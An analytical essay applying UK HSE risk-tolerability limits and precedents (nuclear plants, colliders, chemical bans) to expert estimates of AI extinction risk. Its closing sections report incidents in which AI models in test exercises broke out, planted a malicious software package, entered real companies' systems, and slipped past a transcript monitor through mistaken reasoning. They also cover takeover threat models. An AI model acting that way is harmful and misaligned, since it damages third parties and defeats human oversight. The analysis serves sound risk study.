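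Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes in *AI Survival Stories*. In extinction, no humans are left. In near-extinction, the human population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, AI dominates so completely that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their future. In a loss of control, AI has political power over humanity but may leave people considerable freedom in their private lives. They count the first three as failures to survive, but not loss of control alone.

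These differences matter because HSE's numerical limits apply only to deaths. If AI permanently took control of the world without killing anyone, the individual risk would be zero. Neither numerical limit would apply, though the societal concern would be enormous. The 5% median in the 2023 survey covers both extinction and disempowerment, so only part of it counts toward the limits. Over a century, the individual limit allows a 1% risk of death, and the survey median would reach that if extinction made up at least a fifth of it.

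An estimate of extinction risk alone, however, leaves out other deaths that count towards the individual limit. If AI killed half of humanity at random, each person would have a 1 in 2 chance of dying, so half the probability of that event would be added to everyone's individual risk. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, announced in September 2026 that he was joining OpenAI's board and safety committee. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes his warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He was warning about AI takeover, and said that most people could die but did not predict extinction. If a takeover did kill most people, most of its probability would count towards the individual limit.

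### From forecasts to yearly rates

If a risk is the same every year, a total probability P over T years corresponds to a yearly rate r, where

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Hubinger's estimate gives a probability P of at least 0.1 over a period T of 10 years, so the annual risk r is at least 1.05%, or about 1 in 95. This is roughly 100 times HSE's limit for the public. Where an estimate has no time horizon, the table uses 100 years.

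| Who, and when | Outcome | Total chance | Yearly rate | Multiple of the public limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Above 10% in a decade | Above 1 in 95 | Over 100 |
| 59 people working on existential risk, 2026 (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% before 2100 | 1 in 260 | 39 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 14.4% in a century | 1 in 640 | 16 |
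| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5%, no horizon | 1 in 1,950 | 5 |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 (median) | Extinction | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 4 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 (median) | Extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| LeCun, undated | Not defined | Below 0.01%, no horizon | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 0.01 |

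Axios reports Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% without a time horizon. Over a century, that would be an annual risk of between 1 in 950 and 1 in 450.

Five of the seven rows exceed the limit, three of them by more than ten times. The superforecasters' figure falls in the tolerable region, and LeCun's in the broadly acceptable region. Extending the multiple-death limit gives 1 in 820 billion, and all the figures in the table are far higher than that, except perhaps LeCun's, which has no lower bound.

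The yearly rate implied by the 2023 median of 5% depends on the assumption that it covers a century. If the researchers who gave that answer were thinking of the next 50 years, the rate is about ten times the limit. It would equal the limit over about 510 years and be half the limit over 1,000. Most people who answer such a question probably have the coming decades in mind, so assuming a century is more likely to understate the rate than to exaggerate it.

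### Can a judgement breach an engineer's limit?

Some critics reject these numbers altogether. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received an invitation to the 2023 survey and declined it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that asking them in this way promotes the idea. Another objection is that AI researchers know how to build AI systems but have no special insight into how civilisations end. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. (She also restates it as a chance of extinction by 2030, when he wrote "within the next decade". The shorter period would more than double the yearly rate.)

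HSE's limits are meant for estimates based on observed failures. For a nuclear reactor, engineers trace each sequence of faults that could release radiation. They take each component's failure rate from similar equipment in operation, and combine the rates to get the sequence's probability. For human error, they use mistakes made in comparable tasks, or run experiments. Estimates of AI extinction risk have no similar basis, because nobody has yet operated even one AI that could kill everyone, and measuring a failure rate would take many.

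Researchers haven't agreed on the sequences of events by which AI could cause extinction. Chin (2025) observes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that people mostly describe extinction from AI in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", with few step-by-step accounts of how present systems would lead to it. Chin maps such pathways for six catastrophic risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, but does not assign probabilities to the steps.

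The contrast with nuclear power is large but not total, because HSE was willing to compare a nuclear risk with its limits even when a tenfold allowance in the estimate came from judgement. In the 1988 document, HSE started with a calculated chance of about 1 in a million a year for an uncontrolled release. It then allowed for what it could not quantify by saying that the true figure was higher, but below 1 in 100,000. In 1992 it admitted that it had too little data to predict how often the worst human errors would happen, though it could judge which of two plants had better defences against them. At Three Mile Island, for example, operators misread their instruments and deliberately suspended the emergency cooling.

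HSE had some grounds for thinking that a tenfold allowance for error was enough. Reactors had been running for decades, and HSE reasoned that an error for which there were few data must be rare. This reasoning fails for AI, where the data are missing because the dangerous systems do not exist yet. The allowance for AI could reasonably be far larger than tenfold, and the error could go in either direction. For the true risk to meet the public limit, Hubinger's estimate would have to be too high by a factor of 100, but the median AI researcher's by only a factor of five. It would not be surprising if a guess about an unprecedented event were wrong by a factor of five.

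Cappelen and colleagues break the guess into parts, somewhat as an engineer would. They argue that humanity will survive if any one of four layers of protection holds. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, or people might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that have such goals. They estimate the chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the four estimates to get the chance of destruction. They conclude that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these layers.

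A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, however, does not require extreme confidence. Over a century it allows a total chance of about 1%. The risk would meet this limit if each of the four layers had a 68% chance of holding, since the chance of all four failing would then be about 1%. If the scientific obstacles do not exist, the other three layers would each need a 78% chance of holding. An optimist could believe this without being reckless, but would still have to explain why. The recent leaps that Axios describes in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research make the scientific obstacles look weak. As for the alignment layer, Hubinger says his company does not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence.

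This method still depends on judgement at every step. But declining to estimate the risk doesn't show that it is below the limit. A nuclear operator would not get a licence by telling HSE that the chance of a meltdown was impossible to estimate. If the numbers are as poor as Dietterich and Shendruk think, neither developers nor campaigners can use them to show whether AI is tolerable.

### How much weight must a sceptic give to the alarming view?

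Suppose a sceptic thinks AI almost certainly won't cause extinction, but gives a small probability w to Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk per decade, or about 1.05% a year. If the sceptic takes the risk to be zero if Hubinger is wrong, their overall estimate is w × 1.05% a year. This reaches the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year when w is about 0.95%. A sceptic who otherwise agrees with the median superforecaster would reach the limit when w is only about 0.5%.

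When a single person is unsure which view is correct, this kind of averaging follows from the rules of probability. An engineer who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a batch of valves is defective has to include that case when estimating how often the valves will fail, even though they are probably fine.

The method can give extreme claims a lot of weight. If somebody announced that AI will certainly kill everyone this year, a sceptic who gave the announcement a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true would already be at the limit. But a claim deserves weight only for the reasons behind it, so a person can give an unsupported claim far less than a 1 in 10,000 chance. Hubinger's view has more support, since he works on the problem directly and many researchers in the 2023 survey gave figures of 10% or more. There are also reasons to discount it. People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs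 in AI safety, and Axios notes that some readers suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios also reports that in an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

A regulator can combine several experts' estimates using an ordinary average or a geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together instead of adding them. Suppose one group of experts puts the yearly risk at 1.05% and another puts it at 1 in a million. The combined figure reaches the limit when the first group gets slightly less than 1% of the weight in an ordinary average, or about half the weight in a geometric mean. The geometric mean stops one high estimate from dominating, but it lets a very low one dominate instead, and a single estimate of zero makes the whole result zero.

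Whether a divided panel finds AI intolerable may therefore depend on the formula it uses to combine its members' estimates. But for a member who thinks there is a 5% chance that the alarmed group is right, the risk is at least five times the limit, and using the geometric mean for the panel doesn't change that. To stay below the limit, a sceptic has to be more than 99% sure that Hubinger's view is wrong. This seems too confident when nobody has data that could settle the question and the people who study it disagree so widely.

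### When the danger falls in a few years

Hardly anyone expects the danger to be constant, although a constant yearly rate makes comparison easier. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that Hubinger described the risk from existing models as "low". He was more worried that AI might soon improve itself until it became an existential threat. Extending his 10% a decade at a constant rate would also produce a risk of 65% a century, which he did not claim. If AI far more capable than people arrived and the first ten years passed safely, that would be some evidence that the developers had solved the problem, and the risk in later decades should fall.

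If the whole 10% risk were concentrated in three years of the decade, the risk in each of those years would be about 3.5%, or 345 times the public limit, and the risk in the other seven years would be within the limit. If it were all concentrated in a single year, the risk that year would be 1,000 times the limit.

How the risk is spread over time matters most for the lower estimates. Spread evenly to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about half the limit. But if the danger lasts only ten years, such as the period in which AI first overtakes people, the annual risk is about 1 in 2,600, nearly four times the limit. The 0.38% stays within the limit only if it is spread evenly over at least 38 years. LeCun's estimate of a total chance below 0.01% would meet the limit even if all the risk fell in one year.

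HSE faced a related problem with radiation, since a cancer may appear decades after the exposure that caused it. In the nuclear document, it averaged the total risk over the years in which the worker was exposed. A worker's yearly risk therefore includes the chance of dying much later from that year's exposure. If a regulator treated AI the same way, ten years of development leading to a 10% chance of extinction at the end would count as about 1% a year from the start, and would exceed the limit long before anyone was in immediate danger.

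The comparison is imperfect because a developer can still stop in the ninth year, whereas a worker can't undo a dose of radiation. If stopping that late is realistic, the early years of research impose less risk than the average. If competition or commercial pressure would make stopping unlikely by then, the early years impose nearly all of the risk.

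## Can an outcome be bad enough to rule out however unlikely it is?

If extinction were bad enough to justify banning any activity that might cause it, however unlikely, the disagreement over its probability would not matter. HSE never specifies how bad an outcome must be before an activity has to stop. Several sentences in its documents seem to support such a ban, but in context most of them only allow a regulator to focus on the outcome when choosing precautions.

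### What HSE wrote about extreme outcomes

The strongest wording is in the 2001 document, where HSE says it believes society finds some risks unacceptable because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". HSE says this while explaining what goes wrong when regulators rely on cost-benefit analysis alone, so the remark is mainly a criticism of that method, backed by a claim about public attitudes. HSE clearly sympathises with those attitudes, since it uses them to justify having a top region, but it sets no threshold of severity and names no hazard that crosses one.

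HSE came closer to stating a rule in the nuclear document, which lists the tests that regulators apply to industrial risks. One test is whether the risk is too great "or the outcome so unacceptable that it must be refused altogether". The "or" makes the outcome a separate ground for refusal. But HSE introduces these tests as similar to the ones people use in daily life, and hardly anyone refuses to cross a road because they could be killed. The document also allows reactors to operate if accidents that would kill hundreds of people are rare enough, so HSE evidently did not think hundreds of deaths were unacceptable however unlikely they were. Extinction might be unacceptable however unlikely it is, but HSE was writing about reactors.

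Elsewhere in the 2001 document, HSE says that when it decides which control measures to require, it "may choose to concentrate solely on the consequences" if they are particularly serious or their likelihood is very uncertain. In support, it cites a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, in which the Court of Appeal held that "risks" in the 1974 Act means the possibility of danger, so a prosecutor need not prove actual danger. HSE infers that employers must deal properly with anything that could be dangerous, which usually means controlling it. HSE gives the release of genetically modified organisms as one example of a hazard whose severity outweighs its probability. British regulations require a high standard of control over laboratory work with such organisms but do not forbid it.

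HSE's decisions about particular hazards fit this reading. For instance, HSE would not license the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. In that design, cooling water that turned to steam could speed up the nuclear reaction, producing more heat and more steam until the reaction ran away. HSE licenses other reactors that can also have terrible accidents, but it objects to the Chernobyl design because this mechanism makes such an accident too easy. HSE mentions only two conditions under which it would place an activity in the top region and consider a ban: nobody can find controls they would trust, or society rejects the risk. An extreme outcome can contribute to either condition but is not itself a condition.

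### Precaution when nobody knows the likelihood

HSE has a procedure for severe hazards whose probability nobody can estimate. It is based on the precautionary principle, which a United Nations conference defined in 1992 as the rule that governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage for lack of full scientific certainty. HSE applies the principle to other kinds of harm if two conditions hold. There must be good reason to think that the hazard could do serious harm, however remote the chance, and the science must be too uncertain for anyone to evaluate the possible outcomes confidently enough to continue with an ordinary risk assessment.

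A good reason may be empirical evidence or a "plausible causal hypothesis". Someone can supply one by showing that the activity resembles others known to be dangerous, or by giving a sound theoretical explanation of how it could cause harm. Other experts may need to review that explanation.

If both conditions hold, the regulator constructs credible scenarios of how the harm could happen. These range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on the degree of uncertainty, and should be realistic. HSE gives the example of a chemical suspected of causing cancer. The regulator assumes that exposure will cause cancer and imposes very strict controls.

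In HSE's diagram of the procedure, uncertainty about likelihood increases from top to bottom, and uncertainty about consequences increases from left to right. In the top left corner, a regulator can assess the risk in the ordinary way. Towards the bottom, the regulator gives less weight to probability, until it assumes that the event will happen and considers only how bad it would be. Towards the right, the regulator has to assign consequences that nobody has confirmed. In the bottom right corner, the regulator is close to ignorance about both likelihood and consequences.

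A regulator moves down this diagram because the probability is uncertain, not because it is low. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so an ordinary assessment works for asteroids even though an impact could kill billions.

If a regulator took the bottom of the diagram literally for AI, it would assess AI as if extinction were certain, and the risk would exceed every limit HSE has. This is the closest HSE comes to ruling out a risk on severity alone. But HSE assumes certainty in order to choose controls, and a factory may still use the suspected carcinogen if it keeps exposure low enough. HSE also writes that regulators should consider banning an uncertain hazard where its benefits cannot justify the risks. Benefits therefore count under the precautionary procedure, although HSE disregards them in the top region. This means precaution alone does not justify prohibiting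 AI whatever its benefits.

### Does AI meet the conditions for precaution?

The resemblance route is weak for AI because no technology has yet wiped out the people who made it, and comparisons with one species displacing another are loose. The theoretical route is better. Developers shape an AI system by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them, which may leave it with aims they did not intend. If it then successfully resisted being switched off, nobody could stop it from using the land, energy and materials that people need to live.

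Other experts can examine and dispute each of these steps. The last step, from taking control to killing everyone, is the least developed, and Chin's complaint that such accounts are vague applies mostly to it. This vagueness weakens the hypothesis but probably doesn't make it implausible, because HSE asks only for good reason to think that serious harm might occur.

Some claims about AI would fail this test. One is that a spam filter could lead to extinction, since nobody has described any steps by which it could. Another is that "a clever enough machine could do anything", which contains no mechanism for a reviewer to test. The claim that AI might destroy the universe by running a particle collider like those already built would also fail, because physicists have strong evidence that such collisions are harmless. The hypothesis that passes concerns systems much more capable than people,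 so it doesn't justify precautions against extinction for every product that uses AI.

AI meets the condition about uncertainty more easily, since informed people disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe. Sceptics who dismiss the estimates as guesswork face a difficulty, because HSE turns to precaution when nobody can evaluate the likelihood. Accepting the estimates doesn't help them either, since most exceed the limit for the public. A sceptic can still argue that the causal hypothesis is implausible, but that requires addressing how AI would cause a catastrophe, not just the estimates of its likelihood.

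HSE also warns regulators against treating a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none, though it accepts that continued failure to find any risk after thorough efforts may be informative. From years of ordinary use, people have learned something about the AI systems they were using, but much less about systems that can do things no earlier system could.

On HSE's diagram, extinction belongs at the bottom left, because its likelihood is very uncertain but its consequence is not. Permanent disempowerment is further to the right, because people might live comfortably or miserably under AI rule. A regulator would therefore have to make some assumptions about the harm as well as the probability.

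### Taking a risk seriously without forbidding it

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harm AI was already doing. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) replied that the editors had missed an elementary rule of safety. Under that rule, the worse a failure would be, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

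Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that freezing weather could make the booster seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the chance at about 1 in 100. Price argues that with eight billion lives at stake instead of seven, the burden of proof falls much more heavily on people who want to dismiss a warning than on those who give it.

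HSE follows a similar rule. It would not normally require an employer to plan for an event that is not reasonably foreseeable, such as a severe earthquake in Britain, but it would at a major hazard site, where the earthquake could set off an even greater catastrophe. An operator who has studied the earthquake and designed for it may run the plant. In this example, severity determines what the operator must investigate, and the findings determine what it may do.

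Price does not always separate how much risk is acceptable from how much deserves attention. He calculates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, suggests this as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species, and concludes that the bar for taking the risk seriously is extremely low. But a risk can deserve attention well before it becomes unacceptable. It is also unclear what in AI corresponds to a flight. If it is a year of development, his limit is 1,000 times stricter than HSE's for the public. His limit is still on probability, so an AI project that met it could go ahead.

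### Two colliders that critics feared would destroy the Earth

Physicists have faced a version of this problem. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the collider might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that this was not credible, but he brought up strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but journalists besieged the laboratory. Its director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to investigate.

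Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* examined whether the collider could destroy the Earth by making a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. This could happen only if strange matter was stable in bulk, very small lumps of it lasted long enough, the collider could make such a lump, and the lump had a negative charge, so that it attracted ordinary nuclei. Jaffe and his colleagues thought each of these unlikely. They also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that produce similar collisions naturally. About 10^28 energetic collisions between iron nuclei had taken place on the surface of the Moon without destroying it. They also considered whether a collision could tip the whole universe into a different physical state. They compared the 2 × 10^11 collisions planned at RHIC with about 10^47 natural ones whose effects would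 have reached the Earth by now, which gave an upper bound of 2 in 10^36 on the chance that RHIC would cause such a change.

The strangelet bounds were far weaker because they depended on how strangelets would form and move. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population of about six billion. The table adds yearly rates.

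| Upper bound on the strangelet risk | Over RHIC's ten years | Per year | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 60,000 |
| Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 500 billion | 0.12 |

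These figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it, and Kent accepts that the true risk may well be zero. He objects that physicists presented the bounds as reassuring in themselves. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven group said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this after Kent criticised it, and in the revised version declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revised case. He thinks it clear that nobody would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and argues that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad.

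A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction over ten years would have met HSE's individual limit, since it is about 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times below the limit for a member of the public. The most cautious bound in the revised review is 1 in a million a year, which is on the edge of the broadly acceptable region. Extending HSE's limit for accidents that kill many people to a population of six billion gives a limit of about 1 in 600 billion a year, and even the least cautious bound is slightly above that. Kent derives a stricter limit from British policy on nuclear waste, which tries to keep the yearly risk to a handful of people below one in a million. He scales this up to the whole population and gets 1 in 10^15, or 1 in 10^22 if the loss of future generations counts too. All of these limits make a risk of extinction much harder to justify than a risk of one death, but none of them rules it out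 at every probability.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned a similar review before it started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, and about 10^31 across the visible universe. This alone did not show that black holes made in the LHC would be safe, because one made by a cosmic ray would usually fly through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. They therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can still see the stars. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical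 implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, reached the same conclusion, finding "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

A reviewer who puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion has really shown that it is one in a billion if the review contains no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the full probability as

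P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the reviewer's figure. The calculation by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there would be a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is vastly greater than their bound.

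When RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument for its safety. The Earth's survival is poor evidence, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* they corrected for this and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion a year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their correction also contained a fundamental error. The physicists' smallest figures deserve the least trust. At a conference in Oxford, Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^-40, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such a number being wrong is far greater than the number itself.

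How much a possible flaw in a safety argument matters depends on the limit. If a collider's safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the collider still meets HSE's individual limit as long as the yearly chance of disaster given a flaw is below about 10%, which is easy to believe. To meet the extrapolated limit of 1 in 600 billion, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 600 million, and nobody could establish that. Independent arguments reduce the chance of error because all of them would have to fail together. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for arguing first that small black holes would evaporate, then that any that didn't evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge, and finally that the stars show the remainder to be harmless. But some chance of error always remains, so no safety argument could satisfy a rule that forbade extinction at any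 probability.

### What the collider precedent shows

Both colliders ran. HSE regulated neither, so these cases do not settle how its framework treats extinction risk, but they do show how people responded when the risk was seriously raised. Nobody doubted that destroying the Earth would be as bad as an outcome could be. The reviewers argued about whether it could happen, and the laboratories went ahead once they were satisfied that it could not. They investigated because the outcome would be so severe, but they did not treat severity alone as a reason to stop, even though the expected benefit was mostly a better understanding of physics.

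The physicists believed there was no real risk of extinction, so the precedent does not show that anyone tolerated one. An earlier case comes closer to showing this. Before the first atomic bomb tests, scientists at Los Alamos investigated whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Kent recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance had been more than three in a million, but that calculations had put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, thought that Compton had invented the figure and that it was far too high. Even so, Compton was apparently willing to risk everyone's life if the chance of disaster was small enough.

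AI developers have no evidence comparable to the cosmic-ray evidence. Collisions like those in the colliders have occurred naturally an enormous number of times, often at higher energies, but no one has ever built a machine more capable than people. The closest precedent is probably the arrival of humans, which went badly for many other species. Physicists also had a well-tested theory of what their collisions would produce, and Ellis and colleagues expected to check one of its main assumptions within the first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC. Developers can test today's AI systems, but whether the results will hold for much more capable ones is disputed. Many leading AI researchers are also worried about AI, whereas the people who best understood the colliders were the least worried about them.

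### Would the rule forbid everything?

A rule that ignored probability would forbid almost any action, because nobody can prove that an action has no chance of ending the world. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their argument would stop people from dropping a pencil. They reply that a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel out. Price addresses the same objection as "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands obedience by threatening a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to matter. He concedes that the objection is reasonable but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

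HSE's requirement of a plausible causal hypothesis rules out the pencil and mugger cases, since neither comes with a mechanism. It arguably rules out the collider case too. Jaffe and colleagues observed that "no limit is possible" on the danger if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics, and a regulator applying HSE's requirement would not allow that assumption.

The test does not fully fix the rule, because some disasters with a credible mechanism are still very unlikely. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses could start a pandemic through a well-understood mechanism, and Ord and colleagues note that a worldwide pandemic could kill more than a billion people. If severity and a credible mechanism were enough for a ban, such laboratories would have to close, including those that develop vaccines. Regulators allow them to operate because they can roughly estimate the likelihood of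 a pandemic from the containment measures and the record of past leaks.

Kent is less troubled by the prospect of strict limits. He says nobody should worry that they would make progress impossible until someone identifies particular activities that would have to stop without good reason. He adds that more research before RHIC started could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on its risk a great deal.

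A narrower rule would avoid most of these difficulties by forbidding any activity with a credible route to extinction until someone shows that the likelihood is low. Pencils, colliders and well-run virus laboratories would pass, but AI systems much more capable than people would not, at least for now. This rule still depends on probability, though it places the burden of proof on the developer, as Price wants. HSE comes close to this rule when it tells regulators to assume that a severe and uncertain event will happen. HSE stops short of a ban because it then asks what controls could prevent the event, so a developer with controls that people could trust could continue.

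## Can AI be ruled out because it cannot be controlled or because the public refuses it?

HSE can place an activity in the intolerable region without estimating the probability of harm if nobody has controls that people could trust. It starts with established good practice, which controls most hazards well enough. If a hazard is too new for good practice to exist, or good practice leaves too much risk, HSE looks for other measures. It applies the test of trustworthy controls only when it finds no measures that would make the risk tolerable, which happens occasionally.

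HSE may find no acceptable control measure for either of two reasons. The risks may be "so high and their control inherently so difficult" that nobody would feel confident in any reasonable measure, or the public may refuse the risk and the regulator may be unable to ease its concerns.

In either case, HSE promises only to "give consideration to banning" the activity, although it says earlier in the same document that such activities would be ruled out unless they can be made safer. HSE may have promised less partly because it could not guarantee a ban. In 2001 it advised a commission, which proposed new laws to ministers. HSE also points out that a ban does not solve the problem if the hazard is already widespread. Banning asbestos, for example, leaves it in existing buildings, and it still has to be removed before demolition. This difficulty would not arise with superintelligence, meaning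 AI that outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task, because nobody has built it yet.

### Three bans

HSE gives only three examples of such bans. The first is the 1967 ban on 2-naphthylamine, a carcinogen that is hard to control because it turns straight from a solid into a vapour. HSE gives no death rate for it, and bases its argument on how ill the chemical could make people and how hard it is to contain. The same test can still be applied to AI, even though we have no reliable probabilities for it.

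The second ban covers certain pottery glazes. Glazes containing raw lead compounds used to poison an unacceptably large number of potters. Manufacturers then developed glazes with less lead and learned to frit the lead compounds, melting them into glass and breaking it into granules, so that the body absorbs much less of the lead. The safer glazes became normal practice, and eventually the law required them. By 2001 the ban was more than 40 years old, and employers rarely had to suspend a pottery worker for having too much lead in the blood.

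Cost helped keep both bans in force, even though it is not supposed to matter in the intolerable region. HSE explains that the risks were still real and that controlling them would take disproportionate effort, since industry was already using alternatives. In the tolerable region, disproportionate cost lets an employer carry on without a precaution, but for these substances it was a reason to keep the bans. HSE does not say what it would have recommended if there had been no alternative. An AI developer could fairly object that both precedents concern things people could easily do without.

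The third ban is HSE's only example of public refusal. The Control of Lead at Work Regulations 1998 bar employers from using anyone under 18 in listed jobs in lead smelting, lead refining and the manufacture of lead-acid batteries. They also exclude women who could become pregnant, because lead endangers a foetus more than an adult. The restriction on young people began mainly as an ethical judgement, and a public consultation on the draft regulations confirmed that people still objected to young people doing this work.

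Adults went on smelting lead, so barring teenagers from the work is a weak precedent for closing a whole industry. It may still support a ban on AI. Society presumably protects a 17-year-old more strictly than an adult because the 17-year-old is less able to judge the risk and consent to it. An employer can protect teenagers by keeping them out of a smelter, but an extinction would include them wherever they were, so protecting them from that risk may require banning AI altogether.

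### When Claude reached the internet

In the summer of 2026, it became much clearer how well developers can control AI. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the exercises had left them connected.

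In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with a disposable email address and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic re-ran the model from various points in the record, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real hardly changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

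The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model stopped its attack after working out that the systems were real. That may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most re-runs.

For a regulator, the number of safeguards that failed matters more than the break-ins. The exercise was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models' training was supposed to stop them from attacking outsiders if the isolation failed. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how inadequate this training was. Anthropic later checked whether one of its monitoring systems, which uses another AI model to review transcripts, would have caught the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions,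 because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Engineers use several safeguards because two that each fail once in 100 times will fail together only once in 10,000, if their failures are independent. If a single cause defeats both, they could fail together as often as once in 100. The mistaken reasoning of Mythos 5 was such a cause, because it accompanied the attack and would also have hidden it from the monitor. HSE can trust layers of protection in a reactor partly because a cracked pipe doesn't also cause the alarm to miss the crack.

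Other organisations reported similar incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests. In October, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal AI agents.

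### How much the developers have fixed

Some of Anthropic's findings are reassuring. It found no sign in the four cases that the models had tried to conceal anything, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. It has since built monitors that reliably detect the behaviour and can halt a model mid-task. The filters on its commercial products, which it had switched off for the exercises, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

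Newer models also behaved better when Anthropic simulated the situations and counted how often each model did something severely harmful or tried to break out of its test environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempted breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

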